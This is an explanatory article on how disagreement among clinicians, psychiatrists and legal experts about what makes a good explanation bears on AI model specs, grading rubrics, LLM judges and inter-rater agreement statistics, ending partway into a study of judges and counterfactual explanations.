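# How expert disagreement about good explanations should shape AI communication norms

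## What are communication norms for AI, and where do experts come in?

A communication norm for an AI system is a rule or default about how the system should explain things, including what to include, how long to be, and when to state the limits of an answer. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write many of these norms in a document called a specification, or spec. A spec also covers more serious matters, such as which requests the model should refuse, but much of it is about how the model should communicate. For example, a norm might determine whether an answer about chest pain should open with the most likely cause or the most dangerous one, or whether an answer about a tenancy dispute should cite the statute or paraphrase it.

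Developers take such questions to people whose work involves explaining things, such as physicians and lawyers. These experts comment on drafts, write sample answers, list what a good answer must contain and grade the model's answers. They often disagree, but the model still has to answer the user in some particular way.

Medicine has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2024) examines informed consent, the conversation in which a physician explains a treatment before the patient accepts it. The American Medical Association expects physicians to cover risks, benefits and alternatives in middle-school-level language, and to invite questions. Hospitals standardise the forms, but trainees learn how to build rapport or go beyond the form through informal apprenticeship with senior physicians.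 So a developer who asks physicians to write down what makes a good explanation is asking for something the profession has only partly written down.

### Explaining a subject and explaining a prediction

Researchers use the word "explanation" for two different things, and studies of expert opinion cover both. If a program labels a photograph "wolf", someone might want to know how wolves differ from huskies, which is a question about animals, or why the program chose that label. Menon and colleagues mention a model that told wolves from huskies by the background of the picture. A paragraph on wolf anatomy could explain the animals well without explaining how that model labeled them.

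Both kinds have a long history in computing. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, traces that history through tutoring systems, which teach people, and expert systems, which reach a conclusion and then have to explain it. The review focuses mainly on how systems explain their conclusions. A developer can read the reasons for a prediction directly from a small decision tree, but as Menon and colleagues point out, the available techniques only approximate the reasons for a large neural network's prediction.

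An explanation of a diagnosis fails if the medicine is wrong or the patient cannot follow it. An explanation of a model's prediction can be clear, plausible and medically sound, and still fail because it doesn't describe what the model computed. When a chatbot says "this looks like migraine, because the pain is one-sided and comes with nausea", the sentence reads both as a medical explanation and as an account of how the model reached its answer. Physicians' explanations can be ambiguous in the same way. According to Menon and colleagues, a physician who relied partly on intuition may afterwards offer a narrative that puts the decision into a valid order.

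Most communication norms concern explanations of a subject, such as heart failure or contract law. If experts in a study rated explanations of a model's own prediction instead, how much they agreed is weaker evidence about how they would judge a chatbot's answer on such a subject.

### One norm on its way into a model

Even a norm that seems uncontroversial, such as "say what you are unsure of", has to pass through several stages before it affects what a model writes, and experts can change it at most of them.

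Communication norms for AI begin as written text in a specification, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version has a rule of thumb that the model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Unless the user or developer asks for numbers, the model should say "I think" or "it might be" rather than give percentages. Weather forecasters, who routinely give percentages, might well object to that default.

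AI companies can seek outside opinions on their norms while the text is still a draft. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an open internal process in which any employee can propose changes and dozens have contributed text, and the company also takes public feedback. Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, which also asks for "calibrated uncertainty" (quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for their contributions. Anthropic sought feedback on the draft from various outside experts, and says it will likely consult experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions.

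Example answers come next, because a general rule leaves too much open. One example in the OpenAI document concerns the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" comply with the norm, but "127" violates it because the precision is false. OpenAI wants such examples to be close to a difficult boundary and, secondarily, to show the right tone and style.

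In specialised fields, experts write the examples. For *WHBench* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions on women's health, four to six clinicians independently answered each question. Their answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A clinician who writes a reference answer decides its length, order and number of caveats as well as its medical content, even if the question was only about the medicine.

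The norm then becomes a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. In the finest rubrics, each criterion is a single yes-or-no proposition, such as "states that only a blood test can confirm the diagnosis". For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 such criteria covering 5,000 conversations.

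That is expensive, so language models now write many rubrics instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models derived 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer and labelled each Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. This method doesn't need experts to write the criteria, but if an expert wrote the reference answer, that person's habits can still pass into the rubric.

Somebody also has to decide how much each criterion counts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula, a weighted sum:

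reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the response's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. For example, a hypothetical rubric might have three yes-or-no criteria: the answer names the likely cause (weight 5), states what remains uncertain (weight 3) and stays under 150 words (weight 1). A short, confident answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 6, while a longer, hedged answer that meets the first two earns 8. If a second expert considers the statement of uncertainty clutter and sets its weight to 0, the short answer still earns 6 but the hedged one drops to 5. The ranking reverses even though the experts don't dispute any medical fact.

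Human raters can then apply the rubric, and if they are experts, their opinions enter again as grades. For large volumes, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a person. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google places in its search results, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge 41,180 criteria across 3,474 summaries. The researchers first compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians on 3,000 cases from HealthBench. It scored 0.707 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Some of the gap between 0.707 and 1 comes from disagreement among the physicians, because each case had about two physician grades, and where two physicians disagreed, the judge could match only one of them.

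In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind that scored well. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run that used 402 prompts, with a fifth of them held back for validation. The prompts had an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, and a Google model judged the answers against them. The mean score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. The judging cost about $12. Once the criteria exist, nobody has to consult an expert again, so it matters a lot whose criteria they are.

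Not all companies take this route. Anthropic has Claude itself use the constitution to write sample conversations and rank possible responses, and later versions of Claude can train on the results. An outside expert can then influence Claude through the constitution's wording alone. OpenAI cautions that calibrated uncertainty, personality and safety limits often need different training techniques, so no single method covers every norm in a spec.

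The last step is evaluation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its spec with 596 short conversations, each with its own brief rubric. An LLM judge scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

People check the rubrics by labeling invented responses as compliant or not. The team compares those labels with the rubric's verdicts and, where they conflict, looks for an error in the rubric, the judge's reading of it, or the human label. This works well for Guo and Wolfe's example, a bot that must reply with exactly one haiku. It works less well for deciding whether an answer about chest pain needed another caveat, because two competent physicians could label the same response differently without either making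 an error.

### Measuring how far raters agree

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians each read 20 traces of a baby's heart rate and agree on 17, or 85%. The measure's weakness is that raters who ignored the traces would also agree on some.

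Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common version, calculates pₑ from how often each rater gives each verdict.

Suppose two experts each judge the same 200 answers. Each passes 80% of them, and they agree on 75%:

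| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| First expert fails | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If both experts had passed answers at random, each at the same 80% rate, they would have both passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.22. The experts agreed on 150 answers, compared with the 136 expected on average from random verdicts.

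In the bottom row, the second expert passed 25 of the 40 answers that the first expert rejected. The 75% agreement is therefore little help in identifying bad answers, because most of it comes from answers that both experts passed.

Researchers often attach words to kappa values. On the usual scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses these bands, concedes that they are arbitrary. Kappa can also mislead by being low when raters agree on most answers. Two raters who each pass 92% of answers will agree on about 85% by chance, so if they do agree on 85%, their kappa is roughly zero. Vanbelle and colleagues warn of this problem when the cases are much alike. Some statisticians criticise Cohen's way of estimating chance agreement, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for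 Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* discusses a newer alternative. It is safest to look at percent agreement and kappa together.

Researchers often measure agreement on scaled scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or error. *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, used ICC for overall scores and kappa for single criteria to compare automated grading with a panel of six experts. The ICC was 0.291 for a baseline with broader principles and 0.876 for a detailed yes-or-no rubric. Explanation had the lowest kappa of the study's four kinds of task under both methods, at 0.304 with the baseline and 0.657 with the detailed rubric.

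Krippendorff's alpha works for several raters and for verdicts as well as scores. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As Vanbelle and colleagues explain, its definition of chance assumes that all raters share one rating style, which has an odd consequence when one rater is stricter than another.

If a lenient expert scores three answers 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, and a strict expert scores them 2, 3 and 4, the two experts rank the answers identically. But their scores for each answer differ by 3, so the average squared difference is 9. Across all possible pairs of the six scores, the average squared difference is only 7. Alpha is therefore 1 − 9/7, or about −0.29, which is worse than chance. If the experts differed by one point instead of three, alpha would be about 0.55, so the result depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of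 the scores.

Anyone who sees a negative alpha should therefore check the raters' averages before concluding that the experts hold opposite views of a good explanation. A difference in strictness can still cause problems in training. If the pass mark is 5, the lenient expert passes all three answers and the strict one fails all three, so a model trained on pass-or-fail verdicts would learn different things from the two experts, even though they prefer the same answers.

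## What do clinicians disagree about when they judge an explanation?

Some researchers use questionnaires and interviews to ask clinicians what an explanation should contain, while others give clinicians finished answers to score. The results can differ a lot, because two physicians who both want "clear" explanations may still disagree about whether a particular answer is clear. The questionnaire and interview studies also mostly concern explanations of a model's own prediction, such as why a hospital program flagged a patient, while the scoring studies mostly concern a chatbot's answers on a medical subject.

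### What clinicians want an explanation to contain

Experts agree quite widely on general principles. *Explainable AI* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2024) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire in rounds, each building on the last. Participants rated the importance of 21 attributes of a good explanation, drawn from published papers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Seventeen attributes went through to the second round because more than 70% of participants rated them 5 or higher. All 17 concern explanations of a health model's output.

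In the second round, 94% of participants thought it important that an explanation be comprehensible, and 91% that it communicate uncertainty. Fewer thought it important that an explanation give causal information (72%), fit the time the user has (66%) or answer "what if" questions (66%).

The high figures are less informative than they look. 94% of participants wanted an "informative" explanation, which Kyrimi and colleagues define as one with the necessary and sufficient information to close the user's knowledge gap. Physicians are unlikely to object to that. Participants also rated each attribute separately, so nobody had to give up brevity to get more detail. When they had to choose between two explanations of the same medical case, 88% preferred the more informative version in one case and 72% in the other.

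The figures also combine clinicians' views with those of other people. The 39 participants included roughly equal numbers of health professionals and AI developers, plus a smaller group of theorists such as psychologists and philosophers. There were too few participants to compare the groups. Many of the developers objected that a model that has only learned correlations can't supply causal detail, so the 72% may partly reflect what participants thought feasible.

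Across the studies, clinicians disagree least about whether an explanation should convey uncertainty. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about a program that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Six of the 14 wanted to know how certain the prediction was and whether it might be biased. Counts like this include only people who raised a subject in an open interview, so the other eight may well have agreed.

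Clinicians may disagree more about how to express uncertainty. One of the Australian doctors wanted confidence intervals, and a participant in an American survey thought percentages would make a model much more trustworthy. OpenAI's default is to use phrases such as "I think" rather than numbers. The clinicians were discussing hospital prediction tools, though, and might want a chatbot that talks to patients to express uncertainty differently.

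Clinicians disagree more about length. Seven of the 14 Australian clinicians asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional, and a senior nurse wondered whether people would want the explanation at all. But nine wanted the system to include information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history and other illnesses, and three wanted a detailed analysis of why the patient might be deteriorating. Rahman and colleagues suggest a short display with further detail on demand. That works for a hospital screen, but a developer still has to decide what the short version includes.

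Some of the differences come from the reader's situation. Six of the Australian clinicians thought explanations were more useful for complex patients and decisions, and two thought junior staff needed them more than senior staff. The clinicians also cared less about the explanation when the alert was correct. Rahman and colleagues showed them cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert, or ranked the same reason differently. These discrepancies didn't bother the clinicians much, because they would examine the patient anyway.

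In the American survey, *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, four ways to explain a model's prediction of whether a patient would die in hospital. Two highlighted words in the patient's admission notes, one retrieved similar past patients, and one gave reasons in ordinary prose. Fifteen participants ranked the prose first, and 12 chose LIME, a highlighting method that alters the input to see which words change the prediction. One participant said highlights save time, which clinicians need, but prose would give more in-depth reasoning if they had more time. Hou and Wang conclude that highlights suit urgent care and prose suits calmer stages such as recovery after surgery.

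The popularity of the prose also shows a limit of asking clinicians what they prefer. GPT-4 wrote the prose from the admission notes and a different model's predicted outcome, with instructions to give the top three reasons for and against that outcome. So the prose may not have described what the prediction model computed, and a clinician reading it couldn't tell. No participant rated the prose as unreasonable or hard to understand. In the Delphi study, 84% of participants considered it important for an explanation to match the model's actual behaviour.

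Clinicians also differ about evidence. Hou and Wang's participants found that seeing similar past patients built more trust than seeing highlighted words, yet they ranked this method last for use in real clinical settings. One reason for such doubts, which clinicians gave in earlier interviews described in *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), is that patients who look similar can have very different outcomes. The paper's own interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians suggest that an explanation can also be too simple. Researchers often praise the simplicity of scores that show how much each input contributed to a prediction, but that simplicity can make the scores hard to believe.

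Clinicians' ratings of explanations also don't always match how they explain things themselves. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) gave eight German physicians ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The physicians had to choose between an epileptic seizure, a faint, and a seizure with psychological causes. All eight chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the cases, and in the other two the only exceptions were missing answers.

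For each case, the physicians wrote their own explanation and then rated three generated ones. One gave two findings that supported the diagnosis, one described findings that would have pointed to a different diagnosis, and one ruled out the alternatives. The physicians preferred the explanation that gave supporting findings and gave low ratings to the one that ruled out alternatives, even though ruling out alternatives was among the most common patterns in their own explanations. A developer who relied only on the ratings would have dropped a form of argument that these physicians often use.

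The physicians may have disliked the particular arguments more than the form. The program used the same templates for every case, and the physicians complained in interviews that an explanation should vary with the difficulty of the case. They also disagreed about how much an explanation should include. Some wanted additions such as graphics and patient statistics, while others worried about overload.

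### Three psychiatrists score 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured whether clinicians would give the same chatbot answer the same score, which none of these studies of content did. It tested answers about mental health and found very little agreement. The researchers wrote 90 prompts covering ten kinds of risk, three levels of severity and three levels of directness. For example, one user hints that an after-work routine has become "more elaborate", while another openly describes drinking far more than before. Four models answered every prompt, producing 360 responses.

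Three psychiatrists scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. In a 90-minute calibration session beforehand, they went through the scales, practised on other examples and discussed where their scores differed. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's mean score.

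| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
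| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor has an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by the guideline that Jafari and colleagues use. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores improves reliability somewhat, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Despite these figures, the psychiatrists' scores were often within a point or two of each other. ICC tends to be low when the responses are of similar quality, and most of the mean scores in the table are around 4. Jafari and colleagues also report the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the scores from their mean, which was about 0.52 across the ten kinds of risk. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.67. Even so, a developer training a model needs to know which of two responses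 is better, and the psychiatrists' scores were a poor guide to that.

The results table in Jafari and colleagues' paper shows that psychiatrists disagreed most about responses involving suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations had the highest deviation (0.602), followed by those about suicidal ideation (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the lowest (0.461). Jafari and colleagues state in their abstract that suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, which the table doesn't quite support. The difference between suicidal ideation and ADHD is statistically significant, but it could be quite small (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

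### The dispute over disclaimers

The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries and disclaimers, the factor closest to a communication norm. This factor covers whether a response makes the AI's limits clear and recommends professional help when the user needs it. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

In the interviews, C explained giving high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. C was surprised at how few did, and thought the reminder was essential because an AI can't know how isolated a user is or whom the user might consult. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, which A considered appropriate for a single reply from a chatbot.

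Both positions are reasonable, and they would lead to different chatbots. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may reduce over-reliance on AI but alienate people who depend on easily available support, while looser ones may keep people engaged but confuse them about what they are talking to.

Some of the disagreement comes from the rubric, though. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 meant the response clearly stated the AI's role and recommended professional care when warranted. A response with no disclaimer that sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. C apparently scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. C's reading fits the rubric's wording better, because a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role.

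Separate yes-or-no criteria could have removed much of this problem. A and C would probably agree about whether a response includes a disclaimer that it comes from an AI, and about whether it refers the user to a professional. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, which whoever writes a spec has to decide. Averaging their scores doesn't settle this. A 4 from A and a 2 from C average to 3, but neither psychiatrist thought the response fit the rubric's description of a 3, which is a response with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive.

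The psychiatrists were also less directly opposed than the statistics make them look. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But a negative alpha can also come from a difference in strictness, and C was much stricter than A on this factor. The ICC for the same factor is small but positive, which wouldn't happen if the psychiatrists had generally ranked the responses in opposite orders.

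Jafari and colleagues also stress that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so about 157 of those 170 would have received a 2 even if C's scores were unrelated to A's. The scores show that C applied one rule almost uniformly and that A didn't share it.

### Do clinical outlooks explain the scores?

Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three clinical outlooks, which they identified in interviews after the scoring. Clinician A put safety first and mostly passed responses that couldn't hurt someone, so A had the highest overall mean score (4.19). Clinician B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure (mean 3.76). Clinician C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances (mean 3.64).

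The researchers conclude from this that the disagreement is principled and that further discussion wouldn't resolve it. The psychiatrists had already been through calibration, and longer sessions might only have produced conformity. Their reasons were coherent, so compromising would require someone to give up a clinical philosophy. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," and there may be no correct answer to find.

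The argument is convincing for disclaimers, where a psychiatrist stated a rule and the scores follow it closely, but it is weaker for the other seven factors. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so nobody can separate the effect of the outlook from that person's general strictness. The psychiatrists described their outlooks only after they had finished scoring, and people are good at finding coherent reasons for what they have already done. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement arose because individual psychiatrists scored inconsistently.

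Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scores inconsistently. In the main text, they say that higher scores mean more harm, and conclude that C, who gave the highest scores of the three for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78), saw the responses as more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. But in the rubric the psychiatrists used, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and a 5 for likelihood means no harmful content.

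The rubric's direction, in which a high harm score means less harm, is much more plausible. If high scores meant more harm, all three psychiatrists would have considered the typical response seriously dangerous, including A, who passed most responses because they were safe. The overall means average all eight factors together, so they also only make sense if high harm scores are good. On this reading, C thought the responses were less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, but found them short on disclaimers and empathy. That opinion is coherent, but Jafari and colleagues describe a different one.

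Without the factor for boundaries and disclaimers, C is no longer the strictest rater. C's mean rises to about 3.85, slightly above B's 3.79. Much of C's apparently stricter clinical philosophy comes from a single rule about disclaimers. The other large gap is in empathy.

Another problem is that raters asked for eight scores may not make eight separate judgments. B's ratings for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. B may have formed an overall impression of each response and scored both factors accordingly. The raters' scores for severity and likelihood of harm were also highly correlated, at 0.91, although a harm can be severe and very unlikely.

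Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession. They call their result an existence proof that experts can disagree this much even after calibration. Finding out how often they do would require studying other panels.

### How other panels compare

Other people besides these three disagree about how to respond to suicidal users. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, 15 mental health clinicians rated simulated conversations. Their ratings matched 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected the risk and 36% of the time on whether it took appropriate action. A later validation study of the same test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), examined 229 disagreements between clinicians. In the most common kind (27.5%), one clinician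 chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm", which aren't neighbouring points on the scale.

Clinicians can agree much more closely on how much danger a person is in. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters independently sorted 20 online posts into four levels of suicide risk. Their weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.94 to 0.96, and no two raters differed by more than one level on any post. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that clinicians can agree on the risk and still disagree about what a chatbot should say to the person.

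OpenAI reports higher agreement about whole responses. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. (Some clinicians in the same programme also wrote ideal responses or advised on the desired behaviour.)

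The 71–77% agreement isn't comparable to the ICC of 0.269 that Jafari and colleagues found when they pooled all eight factors, because it isn't corrected for chance. With 74% agreement, kappa, which makes that correction, would be 0.48 if each clinician approved half of the responses, but only about 0.19 if each approved 80%. OpenAI doesn't publish a kappa, but it describes the reliability as "fair" (0.21 to 0.40 on the usual scale).

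A single yes-or-no verdict can also hide a disagreement about content. Two clinicians may both approve a response even though one would have liked a disclaimer. The verdict is enough to decide whether the response was acceptable overall, but it doesn't help decide whether the spec should call for a disclaimer.

Physicians can agree fairly well on whether an answer is correct, even without calibration. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to the same 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average (mean kappa 0.612). They agreed much less about whether a question was easy, medium or hard (alpha 0.208).

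The task was much easier to agree on than the psychiatrists' task. The models only had to fill in a blank in a medical flashcard, so the physicians judged short factual answers, not explanations. They could see the reference answer and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. They abstained more often on hard questions, which removed some cases where they might have disagreed.

Clinicians sometimes disagree about facts as well as style. Alpha for correctness was 0.598 among the German physicians, but only 0.067 among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. The psychiatrists had no reference answer, and their definition of correctness included professional experience and common sense as well as clinical evidence. They were also judging whole replies to people in distress, where it is harder to separate a factual error from bad advice.

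*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison because the same physicians judged the same answers in several respects. The study collected three answers to each of 100 real patient questions, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three of the study's six physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They judged every answer twice, once as a whole and once by rating up to six sampled sentences.

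When the physicians rated whole answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 for correctness and 0.71 for relevance, but only 0.24 for communicating risks. Rating individual sentences raised agreement on correctness to about 0.9 and reduced agreement on relevance to about 0.3, presumably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on risks was between 0.27 and 0.43, depending on how Bologna and colleagues combined the sentence scores.

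Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of categories. It gives higher values than Cohen's kappa when most answers fall into one category. For the two raters who each pass 92% of answers and agree on 85%, Randolph's kappa would be 0.70, while Cohen's would be roughly zero. Since most answers in the study passed for correctness, the 0.74 is generous. But the physicians' agreement on risks was low even by Randolph's kappa.

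An answer's coverage of risks is difficult to judge because a rater has to notice what is missing. A physician can check whether a sentence about a drug is correct by comparing it with medical knowledge. But to decide whether the answer leaves out an important side effect, the physician first needs an opinion about which side effects it should mention to this patient. That is partly a question about communication norms, which a reference book may not settle.

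The study also found a possible bias towards longer answers, even though many clinicians ask for brevity. Physicians' answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when rated as a whole, but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Both models scored above 0.9 when their answers were rated as a whole. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for information. If so, a developer who trains a model on clinicians' overall scores could get longer answers than the clinicians would write themselves.

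## Do judges, lawyers and other experts agree on what a good explanation contains?

Lawyers explain things for a living, mostly in writing, and have written down many of their communication norms. Law schools teach legal writing, and manuals cover topics from the order of an argument to whether to underline. Like clinicians, lawyers widely agree on general principles but differ over particular rules and over what an explanation is for. They also differ over which of two answers is better, though the extent of that disagreement is surprisingly hard to measure.

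### Two authorities on legal writing

*Making Your Case: The Art of Persuading Judges* (2008) is a guide for advocates by Antonin Scalia, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, and Bryan Garner, the editor of Black's Law Dictionary. The two couldn't agree on a few points, so they printed both opinions.

They agreed on most of the advice summarised in *Thoughts on Legal Writing from the Greatest of Them All* (Lebovits, 2019). An advocate should value clarity above every other element of style, drop weak points, give examples of abstract ideas and avoid words that the judge may have to look up. They also wanted advocates to tell the court about important new rulings, even ones that help the other side. Agreement on that last rule means more than agreement on clarity, because the rule concerns content rather than style and following it can weaken the advocate's own case.

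One of the disputes was about contractions. Garner would use them wherever a speaker naturally would. Scalia thought they gained the writer nothing and could offend a judge by seeming like an attempt to be "buddy-buddy", a phrase quoted in *Scalia's "buddy-buddy" contractions*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The post also quotes an earlier dictionary in which Garner was more cautious. He wrote that contractions perhaps didn't belong in briefs and judicial opinions, but that lawyers had no good reason to avoid them in letters to clients. A chatbot that explains a lease to a tenant is doing something closer to writing a client letter than a brief, so a developer who adopted Scalia's rule would be applying advice about writing for judges to a different kind of reader.

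The other disputes concerned footnotes. Garner objected to footnotes that contain arguments because he thought a point that isn't important enough for the main text doesn't belong in the brief. Some courts won't consider an argument that appears only in a footnote. Scalia liked using footnotes to rebut weak counterarguments.

Garner and Scalia disagreed about where to put citations, the strings of volume and page numbers that identify a case. According to an article from the Bar Association of San Francisco, Garner wants these numbers in footnotes, but the court, the year and usually the case name in the text. Scalia wanted the whole citation in the text. So Garner would use footnotes for references but not for arguments, and Scalia would do roughly the reverse. Similar choices arise in chatbot answers, such as whether to put a source after every sentence or at the end, and whether to mention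 minor objections at all.

Garner argues that citations in the text break up the prose and hide weak connections between sentences. The objections to moving them into footnotes are partly practical. Writers who try it often forget to name the court and the year in the text, so the judge's staff have to keep looking down to see how much weight an authority deserves.

Habit also explains part of the disagreement. Jim Humes, a California appellate justice who once taught legal writing, thinks Garner's method sharpens the prose and hopes it will spread. But he still advises lawyers to keep citations in the text, because California judges are used to seeing them there. Polly Estes, an attorney who worked for 12 years at the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, recalled that all but one of its judges preferred citations in the text, though this is only one person's impression. Garner also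 tells advocates to follow a judge's preference when they know it.

Humes therefore agrees with Garner about which style is better and with Scalia about what a lawyer should do. A lawyer rating an answer might mark it down because its style is worse or because readers will find it unfamiliar, and people collecting the ratings couldn't tell which from the score. The second reason might not apply to a chatbot, because most of its readers aren't used to reading briefs.

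These disputes show that long experience doesn't remove disagreement, since both writers had spent decades thinking about the same kind of document for the same kind of reader. They don't show how often lawyers disagree, because they involve two unusually opinionated writers.

### What lawyers want from an explanation of a prediction

Legal experts can also agree with each other and reject what a designer considers a good explanation. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting American judges to think aloud while deciding whether to release defendants before trial. All eight worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a defendant's age, pending charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. A second step turns the scores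 into a recommendation, such as release with one phone call a month.

The judges first decided each invented case with only the tool's recommendation. They then saw a counterfactual explanation, which states how the recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, such as one fewer missed court date. Yacoby and colleagues hoped this would show the judges how sensitive the tool was. A judge who learned that a single old conviction had moved the recommendation several steps might look into that conviction, or trust the tool less. The researchers followed advice from psychology on making counterfactuals intuitive, so they changed only one thing at a time and kept the change small.

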